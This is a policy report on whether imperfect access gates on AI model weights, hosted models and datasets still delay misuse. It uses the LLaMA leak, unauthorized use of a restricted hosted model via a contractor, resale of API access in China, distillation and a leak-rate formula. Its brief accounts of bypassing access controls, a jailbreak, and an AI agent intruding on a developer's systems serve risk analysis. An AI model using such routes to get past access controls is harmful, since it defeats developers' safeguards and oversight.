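# Do Leaky Access Gates on AI Models and Datasets Still Buy Friction and Delay?

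## What access gates are and why leaks put them in question

An access gate is any step a person must pass to get an AI artifact, such as a trained model or its training data. The step may be a box to tick, a form that asks for a name and email address, or a developer's decision to give access only to a few chosen organizations. Some developers use gates to enforce a license, and others because they fear a few users would misuse the artifact. Many gated artifacts leak, meaning that they reach someone the developer wanted to exclude. Meta first offered its language model LLaMA only to researchers, but it soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether a leaky gate still does any good.

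### What sits behind the gate

Gates control access to model weights, hosted models, training datasets and test datasets. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. With hosted access, the user sends requests to a model on the developer's servers and never holds the file. A training dataset is the material from which a model learns. A test dataset is a set of questions or prompts that researchers use to evaluate a model. Its makers may want a gate to keep the questions out of the next model's training data, where they would inflate its scores, or to keep the prompts away from people who would misuse them.

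Gates on test datasets are uncommon even where the second reason applies. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviewed thirteen collections of prompts that ask for malicious code, used to test whether coding models refuse. All thirteen were open to everyone from their first release. The review counts this as a gap in the field, since a request form is one of the few obstacles to bulk copying by hostile users.

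### Kinds of gate

Five gates cover most cases, and they differ mainly in how much the gatekeeper learns about the applicant.

| Gate | What it checks | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through terms | Someone agreed to the conditions | Who that person is, or whether they will keep to the conditions |
| Sharing contact details | The applicant supplied a name and an address, which leaves a record | Whether the details are true, unless somebody verifies them |
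| Approval by hand | The applicant's stated identity and purpose satisfied a reviewer | Whether the stated purpose is the real one, and where the file goes next |
| Vetted partner list | The developer knows the organization and chose it in advance | What each employee does, and how well the organization guards its access |
| Withholding altogether | Nothing, since no outsider gets in | Theft, and leaks by the developer's own staff |

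Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, lets uploaders switch on the middle gates. According to its *Hub documentation*, the default setting automatically approves any user who shares their personal information. Uploaders can instead choose to accept or reject each request manually. The *Hub documentation* on gated collections explains that uploaders can also download a list of the people with access and reject any of them later. Rejecting someone does not delete files they have already downloaded.

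Automatic approval is weak because nobody checks the details users give. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) studied how sites such as Hugging Face police what users upload. They suggested that a form with unverified contact details could be more "friction theatre" than real prevention of abuse. As they noted, a user who has given a name may be easier to hold liable, but only if the name is real.

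Reviewers who approve requests by hand see mostly what the applicant chooses to write. After being refused access to one of Meta's image models, a user called hallowheart posted *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, restating an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology, a purpose (research on robotic manipulation) and a promise to follow the license. A dishonest applicant could have written the same things. Reviewers are also inconsistent. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user describes getting one of Meta's language models from Meta's own site after being refused the same model on Hugging Face, so it is hard to see what risk that refusal could have reduced.

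Developers tend to choose who can use their most sensitive systems. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did this in 2026 with Mythos, a model that is good at finding security holes in software. It limited Mythos to organizations it had vetted and offered Fable 5, a sister model with extra safeguards, to anyone (Masnick and Gellis, 2026).

Developers and platforms sometimes withhold access after considering milder gates. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful message board and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The company's chief executive first proposed leaving it up with more warnings and without the one-click tools that let lay users try it. Staff then blocked access completely. Gorwa and Veale recount one employee's explanation that the team could find no license or gate that would guarantee research-only use. The same problem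 affects every gate that hands over a copy, because the check happens once, before the download, and the use comes later.

### How common gates are

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traces the complete download history of Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. Paid annotators recorded whether each of the 2,875 most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads, had a gate. In 2025 gated models received about 3.6% of downloads. About 2.4% went to models whose users only had to accept conditions, and 1.2% to models whose users also had to provide information. Both shares were close to zero before 2023.

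Most of these gates probably have more to do with licensing than with safety. Longpre and colleagues did not sort them by purpose, but their leading example is Meta's Llama series, and the Llama gate is a licensing form. Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face*, a guide for engineers, tells users of Llama 2 to read the license agreement, fill in their details, tick a box, and wait up to one working day for an email. Hugging Face lists early access to research models, ahead of a wider release, as a common use of gates. Because very little of what the gates guard is dangerous, the 3.6% is a fair measure of how common gating has become but a poor guide to how well gates hold back dangerous material.

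### Why a leak is permanent

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, limit how many requests a user makes, spot odd behavior, cut a user off, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer loses all these controls over any downloaded copy. The new holder can retrain the model for another purpose, strip out its safety training and pass it on without the developer's help or knowledge.

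A company that hosts a model can cut off access and later restore it to selected users. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after someone found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic shut off access to both models. About two weeks later, Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, reported that selected organizations were getting Mythos back. Nobody could do that with a file copied to thousands of private disks. But if a user has already found a security hole with the model's help, closing the account doesn't take away that knowledge.

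Websites can take down model weights that were leaked or that developers regret releasing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence written for governments, describes such removals as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. It adds that motivated people can still get a copy if anyone has saved the file or posted it elsewhere.

Datasets can also leak irreversibly once people download them, but a gatekeeper can let researchers use a dataset without handing it over. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recommends trusted research environments for the most sensitive biological data. Approved researchers send their code to the secured data and receive only results that pass a check. Health researchers in England and the United States already work this way, though not yet for large AI training runs.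 This is closer to hosted access, which the owner can withdraw. It requires money and computing capacity, and researchers can't work on their own machines.

### What counts as hazardous

Most gated artifacts are harmless, so this report's question matters most for the few hazardous ones, which would give real help to someone trying to cause serious harm.

In biology, an example is data from which a model could learn what makes a virus spread more easily between people or escape their immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues sort pathogen data into five levels by how much each type would add to dangerous capabilities. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. They want controls only for the narrow remainder, and mainly for data that scientists have yet to produce. Part of their evidence that data matters is that two biological models performed worse on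 tasks about certain viruses when developers left out data on those viruses. They concede that the scheme would need revision if models learn to infer the dangerous properties from ordinary data.

Gates also matter more for biological models than for chatbots, which can refuse requests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that a model trained on biological sequences cannot infer what its user intends or refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on controls outside the model.

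In cybersecurity, a hospital's security team can use a model like Mythos to find and repair weaknesses, and an extortion gang can use the same ability to break in. The gatekeeper has to judge the user, since the two groups' requests may look identical.

### The case against leaky gates

Critics of leaky gates point out that one escaped copy is enough to defeat a gate. In his *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, the writer Cory Doctorow made this argument about digital rights management, the technical locks that publishers put on music and films. Defenders of the locks had conceded that experts would break them but claimed the locks would still slow down ordinary people, like a speed bump. Doctorow replied that ordinary people do not need to break the locks because they only need to search for a copy that an expert has already unlocked.

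Applied to AI, the argument is that a gate stops the wrong people. Honest researchers fill in the form, wait, and are sometimes refused, while a misuser willing to spend time or money or take a legal risk uses the leaked copy. Gates may also hurt defenders. During the export controls on Mythos, iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported the complaint that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage. A developer that has a gate may also feel less pressure to take harder measures.

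Critics can call such a measure "security theater". The security technologist Bruce Schneier introduced the term in his book *Beyond Fear* (2003), according to *Security Theater*, Barry Popik's entry on the phrase's origin. Schneier's *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) defines it as measures that "make people feel more secure without doing anything to actually improve their security". One of his examples is much like an unverified web form. Guards in office buildings ask visitors for photo identification, but nobody has explained how knowing that a visitor has a card with a photo on it improves security.

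*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defends one example of security theater, the electronic bracelets that hospitals put on newborn babies. Abductions were so rare, about 1 in 375,000 births, that the bracelets mostly served to calm parents, and Schneier thought that was worth their low price. But he usually complained that the costs of security theater far outweigh its benefits and that it lets officials skip the real work.

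### The case for them

Defenders of imperfect gates can accept nearly all of this and still disagree with the conclusion. Schneier defines theater as a measure that improves nothing. A leak proves that the gate failed to stop somebody, but it doesn't show whether the gate stopped anyone else or delayed that person for half a year.

Much of the defenders' case rests on casual misusers, who would do harm if the means were easy to get but give up at a small obstacle. Such people may never learn that a leaked copy exists, may distrust a file from a stranger, or may lose interest. Defenders add that the time before a leak is valuable too, because people can use it to repair software or prepare a medical response. For hazards that could kill very many people, even a modest cut in the number of people who get the material might justify a lot of inconvenience.

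Doctorow's argument is strongest for files that people can use as soon as they have them, such as songs. That is nearly true of small datasets, but not of large model weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates the release of an artifact from its accessibility, meaning whether a particular person can use it. It puts the cost of the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, at $200,000 or more. That cost is a weak argument for gates, since it is the same whether or not the model ever had one. Renting the machines is also often easier than buying them, and much smaller models run on a personal computer.

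### Harm compared with what

Both sides can go wrong by picking a convenient comparison. A critic who sets a leaky gate beside a perfect one will always find it wanting. A defender who sets it beside a world with no similar tools will give it credit for stopping things that people could have done anyway. The comparison that matters is between the harm that would follow with the gate and the harm that would follow without it, given everything else that is available:

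benefit of the gate = (harm without the gate) − (harm with the gate) − (cost to honest users)

Harm that people would do with other tools either way appears in both of the first two terms and cancels. Policy writers call this idea marginal risk when they apply it to releasing a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that releasing an open model adds very little risk if the model only repeats what is already easy to get elsewhere. A gate around that model would then prevent very little harm. The framework also notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available, so developers often make this judgment without the data it requires.

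The baseline also changes as other developers release models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. A gate on a general ability may therefore have only months to work before a rival publishes something equivalent. Independent availability is the point at which people can get equivalent material without the gated artifact. The report also warns that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase. Similarly, if every developer decides that someone else's open release has made its own gate pointless, nobody keeps one, and gates do become pointless.

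A leaky gate could reduce harm in three ways. It can add friction, meaning the time, effort, skill, risk or embarrassment involved in getting the artifact. It can delay misusers' access, which lengthens what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer, a period in which defenses can catch up. It can also set norms by signaling that responsible people don't share certain material.

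The value of these effects depends heavily on the leak rate, which is the expected number of leaks per year, and the time to independent availability. If a gate has a leak rate of two per year, the first leak comes after six months on average. If a rival will publish an equivalent in three months, the gate delays access by at most three months, even if it never leaks. If no equivalent will appear for three years, the gate keeps the model or dataset scarce for about six months. For up to two and a half years after that, only leaked copies are available outside the gate, and the gate's value depends on how hard they are to find and use.

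## How gated artifacts leak, and how quickly

The more people a gate lets through, the more ways an artifact can leak. The simplest is for an approved recipient to share the file. A single upload put LLaMA on BitTorrent about a week after Meta announced it. A file can also leak without the recipient meaning any harm, from a shared folder or from a university computer that somebody later breaks into. If every recipient has an identical file, the developer usually can't tell whose copy leaked.

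### A contractor's access to Mythos Preview

Users of a hosted model have no file to pass on, but they can share their access. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving defenders a head start, had eleven outside launch partners, and about 40 other organizations also had access.

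A handful of unapproved people in a private online forum started using Anthropic's Mythos model on the day it was announced and kept using it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later, on April 21. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. The group guessed where the model was from information about Anthropic's usual practices that hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor.

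Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents, but the group also gave the reporters screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access went beyond that vendor's systems. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and had not used the model for attacks.

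Anthropic had vetted organizations, but individuals use the accounts. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, guessed that thousands of people at the partner companies could use Mythos, and he thought a leak "was bound to happen". The person who reportedly helped the forum group worked for a contractor, so a count of partner employees would not have included them. Hosted access should let the developer notice an intruder and cut them off, but this group still had access when Bloomberg's story came out. Anthropic said it was investigating a report, so its own monitoring may not have caught them.

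The list of approved organizations then grew quickly. Anthropic submitted 111 organizations for government approval and added 50 more without promptly telling officials, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. While checking the additions, the White House reportedly found a South Korean telecom company that it suspected of links with China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* identifies the company as SK Telecom and traces the concern to its parent group's business in China. Anthropic revoked the carrier's access as soon as the White House asked. Korea's three main carriers denied involvement in the export ban. None of these reports describes a leak.

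Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials imposed the June export controls partly because they believed a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti relied on one unnamed person for this and could not establish which group it was or how it gained access. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when the two discussed the controls.

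### Resold access

Other people sell access as a business. American developers ban the use of their models in China, and resellers there get around the ban. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) describes about six such businesses in one Beijing office building. They advertise openly, take payment in yuan, and forward each customer's request to Claude or ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that the building has roughly 30 tenants and that the count of six comes from one occupant.

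Resale can turn one account into access for many people. If the developer closes the account, the reseller can try to open another, so the developer has to keep finding new accounts. But the number of resellers overstates how much real access gets through. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, which summarizes an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, attributes the low prices partly to stolen credentials and partly to resellers giving some other model to customers who paid for Claude.

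These reports are about Claude and ChatGPT, which paying customers elsewhere can use legitimately, and they do not show that anyone resold Mythos. The closest case with known dates is its sister model Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in early June 2026 but not to users in China. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that people there immediately began posting their impressions of it. They lost access a few days later, along with everyone else, when the export controls began.

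### Derived models and datasets

Someone with an approved copy of a model can retrain it for a new purpose and publish the result. On Hugging Face, the new model has no gate unless its uploader adds one, and it may still have most of the original's abilities. The same goes for a dataset that someone cleans, translates or merges into a larger one. People who do this may not think of it as leaking, particularly if the gate only asked them to tick a box.

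A hosted model can leak in a weaker form through its answers. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one, and Albergotti notes that China could try this with Mythos. The Claude resellers already collect and sell suitable training data, namely their customers' prompts and the model's replies. The buyer never gets the original weights, and the imitation may be much worse, so it is hard to say when distillation counts as a leak of the gated artifact.

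### Test questions in a model's reasoning

Gated material can also leak without anyone deciding to share it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), first posted in August 2026, tested whether small language models do better on hard questions if they answer many times and take a majority vote. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a gated set of 198 graduate-level science problems, and the project's policy was never to publish their text. Each saved record contained a hash of the prompt (a short code that identifies a text without revealing it) and the model's written reasoning.

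Before releasing these records, Bahuguna searched the files for short runs of text from the gated questions. The search found 5,669 matches in 198 files, and 20,376 in the full set of raw files meant for release. The project had never saved a prompt, but the models had restated the questions while working through them, so the questions were in the answers. Each match is only a run of text, so these figures do not count separate questions.

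Bahuguna published the derived numbers openly and put the raw reasoning behind a request form, on the same terms as GPQA itself. Anyone who publishes a model's reasoning on a gated test risks leaking its questions, a problem Bahuguna had not seen mentioned before. Some public collections of reasoning may therefore contain gated questions, and a developer who trains on such a collection would also be training on the test.

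### How long the gates lasted

The table gives the dated cases, along with two gates that appear to have held.

| Artifact and gate | What got out | Time to leak | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights, for researchers only | The file itself | About 7 days | The file was public on BitTorrent |
| Mythos Preview, hosted for chosen organizations | Use of the model by a private forum | Same day; public after 14 days | Bloomberg: one unnamed person, documents and a demonstration |
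| Mythos, hosted for chosen organizations | Suspected use by a China-linked group | At most 66 days, if it happened | Albergotti: one unnamed person |
| Fable 5, hosted and barred in China | Use of the model from China | A few days at most | Users' own posts |
| GPQA questions inside saved reasoning | Nothing, because a check stopped the release | No leak | Bahuguna's own account |
| Weights of Anthropic's models, withheld | Nothing reported | No leak reported by late October 2026 | Anthropic's statement about one intrusion |

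The last row needs some explanation. In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral used an AI agent to get into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached meeting notes, pay details and internal messages. Anthropic said they had not reached any model weights or source code, its monitoring had spotted some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it closed the access the same day. This is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because it is the company's own account of a single intrusion. Still, the people who got into Mythos in April only used it on somebody else's servers, and none of the reports about them mentions a copy of the model.

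The table is a poor guide to the typical gate because gates that hold are rarely reported. A developer has little reason to announce that nobody has stolen a dataset this year, and may not know if somebody has. Suppose there are eleven similar gates, and one leaks after a week while the other ten hold for a year. That is one leak in about ten years of gate time, or roughly 0.1 leaks per gate per year. Someone who heard only about the failure would estimate 52.

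### A formula for the leak rate

Suppose N people hold an artifact, meaning that they have the file or can use the hosted model, and each has a small chance p per year of leaking it, whether deliberately or by accident. If they act independently, the leak rate is the sum of their individual rates:

leak rate = pN

To get the chance of a leak by time t, divide t into many short intervals of length d. The chance that nobody leaks during one interval is about 1 − pNd. There are t/d intervals, so the chance that nobody leaks during any of them is (1 − pNd) multiplied by itself t/d times. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−pNt), and so:

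chance of a leak by time t = 1 − exp(−pNt)

The average time to the first leak is 1/(pN) years. Half of all such gates leak within about 0.69/(pN) years, which is less than the average because a few long-lived gates pull it up.

A developer can lower the rate by admitting fewer people or more careful ones. Halving either N or p doubles the average time to a leak. If the number of holders changes over time, the total number of holder-years replaces Nt. A gate with 1,000 holders for six months and 3,000 for the next six accumulates 2,000 holder-years, so it has the same risk as one with 2,000 holders all year.

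Holders vary in how careful they are, so the leak rate is the sum of their individual values of p. If 999 people each have a 4-in-a-million chance of leaking in a year and one careless person has a one-in-two chance, nearly all the risk comes from that person. Outsiders may also get in without a holder's help, which adds a term that does not depend on N. The Mythos group seems to have combined the two, since it had a contractor among its members and still had to guess the address.

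### Grimes's estimates of p

Nobody has measured p for AI artifacts. The closest figures come from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which estimates how long a large group could keep a secret such as a faked moon landing. Grimes looked at three real secrets that insiders eventually exposed: PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance program; the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests; and the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated after penicillin had become an effective cure. For each, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and solved for p.

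| Secret | People who might have known | Years until exposure | Estimated p, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 in 10,000 |

Grimes deliberately used numbers of people that are too high, because he wanted the lowest plausible p to give conspiracy theories every benefit of the doubt. The 30,000 for PRISM is the agency's whole staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. If only 3,000 knew, p would be ten times as large. The durations are also debatable. Counting the FBI secret from the laboratory's founding in 1932, instead of from 1992, when the bureau knew about the problems, would cut that estimate of p to about a tenth.

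Grimes acknowledges a bias in the other direction. All three secrets came out, so the method may overestimate how often secrets leak. The table of AI leaks has the same problem. Grimes thought the generous head counts more than made up for this bias, and pointed out that even small conspiracies such as Watergate were exposed quickly. That may be right for conspiracies, but nobody can check it against secrets that haven't come out.

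Critics found a mathematical mistake in Grimes's formula soon after publication. When the number of conspirators fell over time, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out could fall too. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes had put a changing leak rate into a formula that works only for a constant one. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced it with a version that adds up the rate over time, much like counting holder-years. This did not change the results for a constant number of people, on which the paper's conclusions depended.

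Other objections in the same discussion matter more for AI gates. Martin Robbins argued that three cases can't give a general value of p when one is more than 50 times the others. Richard Tol thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a fair defense of the argument against conspiracy theories, which needs only a low value of p. But somebody planning a gate needs a typical value, so Robbins's objection still applies. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the lowest 2016 value and made no new estimates.

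### A hidden limit of one leak a year

Grimes's formula sets the yearly leak rate to 1 − (1 − p)^N, the probability that at least one person leaks in a year, instead of pN. For small values the two are almost identical, and using pN would barely change the three estimates of p. But a probability can't exceed one, so the formula never allows more than one expected leak a year, however many people hold the secret. The chance of a leak in the first week is then at most 1 − exp(−1/52), or about 2%, so the formula would make a leak as fast as LLaMA's rare even if every holder were certain to leak within the year.

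The limit of one leak a year comes from measuring time in years, as Grimes's 2021 paper shows without discussing it. That paper measures time in weeks, which allows up to one leak a week, and finds that a secret involving 886,640 drug company employees would have an even chance of coming out within 11 weeks. With the same p per year, the 2016 version of the formula gives about 37 weeks. The simple pN formula gives about 10 weeks whichever unit is used, so it suits AI gates better, since some leaks take only days.

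### An example with 1,000 holders

With 1,000 holders, Grimes's values of p give very different answers.

| p, per holder per year | Leak rate | Chance of a leak in 1 year | Chance in 5 years | Average time to a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 in a million | 0.004 a year | 0.4% | 2% | 244 years |
| 2.45 in 10,000 | 0.245 a year | 22% | 71% | 4 years |

If the lower value applied to AI, a gate with 1,000 holders would be close to permanent. Even at the higher value, most gates would outlast the lead a closed model usually has over open ones, which is less than a year.

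The recorded AI leaks suggest a much larger p, the chance that a given holder leaks in a year. Suppose a gate with 1,000 holders leaks after one week. If that is the average for such gates, the leak rate is 52 a year and p is 52/1,000, or about 0.05. That is more than 200 times Grimes's highest estimate.

This figure depends on an assumed N and a single leak. With 100 holders p would be about 0.5, and with 10,000 it would be about 0.005. Even if N were 1,000, one observed leak time leaves the rate very uncertain, with a 95% interval for p from about 0.001 to 0.19. Choosing an example because it leaked quickly also biases the estimate upward.

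Two differences still suggest a higher p for AI artifacts than for Grimes's secrets. The people who kept those secrets could lose their careers if the truth came out, while a researcher who shares a model with a friend may expect no consequences. Passing on a file or a login also takes only a few minutes, whereas Frederic Whitehurst spent years writing to his superiors to expose the FBI's forensic work.

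The leak rate probably also falls over time, although the formula treats p as constant. People who collect unreleased models are most interested on launch day, and they try the easiest ways in first. The Mythos group was already looking for unreleased models when Anthropic announced this one. If that is the usual pattern, a gate that survives its first month may last much longer than its early leak rate suggests, and a developer would do better to watch access most closely in the first few days.

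## What happens after the first copy escapes

A leak gives one outsider a copy, but the model or dataset becomes widely available only when an ordinary person can find a copy and get it working, which may never happen. The formula for the leak rate predicts only the leak. After that, the gate's usefulness depends on the obstacles that remain.

| Stage | What changes | What still stands in the way |
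|---|---|---|
| One outside copy | An outsider has the file | Almost everything, since few people know the copy exists or whom to ask for it |
| Mirrors | People put copies on other sites, without the original gate | Finding a copy, trusting the file, hardware, skill and legal risk |
| Smaller and easier versions | People shrink the model to fit ordinary computers and retrain it for novices | Finding a copy, trusting the file, some skill and legal risk |
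| Search results and tutorials | A simple search leads to a copy and instructions | Legal risk, and some doubt about the file |

Some artifacts skip stages. A small dataset, for example, needs no special hardware or skill. Other artifacts stall because nobody cares enough to copy them. LLaMA went through all four stages in less than a month.

### LLaMA's first month

Meta started taking applications for LLaMA on February 24, 2023. It offered the model to researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organizations who accepted a noncommercial license, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA*. On March 3, someone posted a torrent link on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

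A copy soon became easy to find. Someone proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. Meta never accepted the change, but anyone could read the proposal. The programmer Simon Willison recalled in a talk, summarized by AI Engineer, that people got the weights from that link.

A file from 4chan might be fake or contain malicious code, so people also needed a reason to trust it. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked model with Meta's official version and told The Verge that the two matched. One published check like this can reassure thousands of people.

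Hardware looked like a bigger problem. Stella Biderman, who directed the AI research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people didn't own the machines to run the largest version. Even the smallest took one early user about 22 GB of graphics memory, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. But by March 11, Willison (2023) was running the smallest version on a MacBook from a 4 GB file.

The file was small because of quantization, which stores each of a model's numbers less precisely. The smallest LLaMA has about 7 billion numbers, which fill 14 GB at 16 bits each and 3.5 GB, plus some overhead, at 4 bits each. Georgi Gerganov's free program llama.cpp quantized the model and ran the quantized version. The program contained none of Meta's weights, so removing copies of the weights from websites would not have removed it.

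Hardware becomes less of an obstacle to running a leaked model over time, even if nobody modifies the file, because computers and software improve. Willison (2023) noted that a compressed chat model with 13 billion parameters needed only 7.5 GB of graphics memory. Willison (2026) ran a model with 27 billion parameters on a laptop.

Using LLaMA also took skill at first, because Meta had not trained it to hold a conversation. Researchers at Stanford University soon retrained it to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. Vicuna, another model derived from LLaMA, cost about $300 to train, according to the blog post *The Llamas are Coming* (2023). In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) compared these weeks to August 2022, when the open release of the image generator Stable Diffusion let people run and alter such a model on their own machines.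 By March 18, Replicate was marveling in *Week 3 of LLaMA* (2023) at how much people had already built.

Legal risk lasted longer, but it mainly held back people who meant no harm. The Stanford team withheld Alpaca's trained weights while it discussed them with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* noted that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers obeyed the license.

### Meta's takedown requests

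After the leak, Meta said it would not stop its open research practices, according to Guzman (2023) in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

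Meta asked websites to remove copies of LLaMA. Meta's notice to GitHub (2023), dated March 20, named a single project and alleged that it hosted LLaMA or helped people download it. GitHub lets users copy each other's projects with one click. Because the notice claimed that most copies of this project also infringed Meta's rights, GitHub removed the project and its copies, 403 in all.

The removal shows how much a takedown can achieve when one company hosts all the copies. But by then the torrent had been out for 17 days and the laptop version for at least nine, and the notice could not stop torrent users from sharing the file. It probably mainly affected people who would have looked only on GitHub.

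### The harm people predicted

After LLaMA leaked, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish warned people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were more skeptical. They wrote that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use of language models for some time, but nobody seemed to have documented a case.

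Three months after LLaMA leaked, there was still little documented misuse. In a U.S. Senate letter of June 6, 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley warned Meta's chief executive about spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They noted that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a message pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, but they cited no case of anyone using it that way. The only actual events they cited were that people had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and that Stanford had taken down its Alpaca chatbot after it gave wrong and troubling answers.

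Some of the bad publicity had nothing to do with the leak. Stanford's researchers were already discussing Alpaca with Meta. Software engineer Alfredo Ortega turned LLaMA into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech, but he said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. A gate that approved the same users and never leaked might have allowed both projects.

The short list is also weak evidence that the leak was harmless, because a phishing email written with LLaMA looks like any other and criminals rarely name their tools. The senators asked Meta what it had done to track fraud and spam that used the model. They also asked how many researchers it had approved, which is N in the formula for the leak rate.

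Later releases make the leak's effect hard to isolate. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, the successor model, to nearly anyone who accepted its license, so the leak was outsiders' main source of a Meta language model for only about four and a half months. Anyone who started misusing one of Meta's models after that could have got it with permission. In 2026 Meta returned to open-weight releases with Muse Glimmer, under a standard open-source license that Willison (2026) considers an improvement on the Llama terms.

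The leak could have had a longer effect if it pushed Meta toward open releases, but the evidence for this is thin. Meta said within days that it would continue its open research, and the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. Meta might have released Llama 2 in the same way without the leak. But programmers wrote software such as llama.cpp during those first weeks, which people could then use with later open models.

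### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Datasets can stay in use for years after their makers withdraw them. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied DukeMTMC, a collection of videos of people on Duke University's campus, and MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces. Both disappeared from their official sites in 2019 after critics objected to how the makers had collected the images and how others were using them.

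The team listed each dataset's derivatives (datasets or models that other people had built from it) and used an academic search engine to find papers that cited a dataset or one of its derivatives. Peng read a sample of 946 papers and recorded whether each had used the data. For the two withdrawn datasets, the sample was about 20% of the papers found.

| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,393 | 1,404 |
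| Papers read | 275 | 276 |
| Papers read that used the data | 114 | 179 |
| Uses in the sampled papers published in 2020 | 73 | 54 |
| What remained available | Two derived datasets, but not the original | The original, five derived datasets and 20 code repositories with trained models |

If the sample is typical, researchers used DukeMTMC or its derivatives about 370 times in papers published in 2020, the year after its withdrawal. That is probably an underestimate, since the team could not find every derivative. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an earlier post by the same team, reports at least 135 papers that used the data after the takedown, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. The post dates the takedown to June 2019 and the later paper to April, but this makes little difference to the result.

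Peng and colleagues use the term "runaway data" for datasets whose copies and derivatives had spread so widely that removing the original could not cut off access. DukeMTMC is the clearest example. Peng and colleagues could not find the original anywhere, but researchers kept using a cropped version made for testing whether software can recognize the same person on different cameras.

Copies also lose the conditions attached to the original. Microsoft's license for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only noncommercial research, but just three of the 21 repositories with models trained on the dataset had the same restriction.

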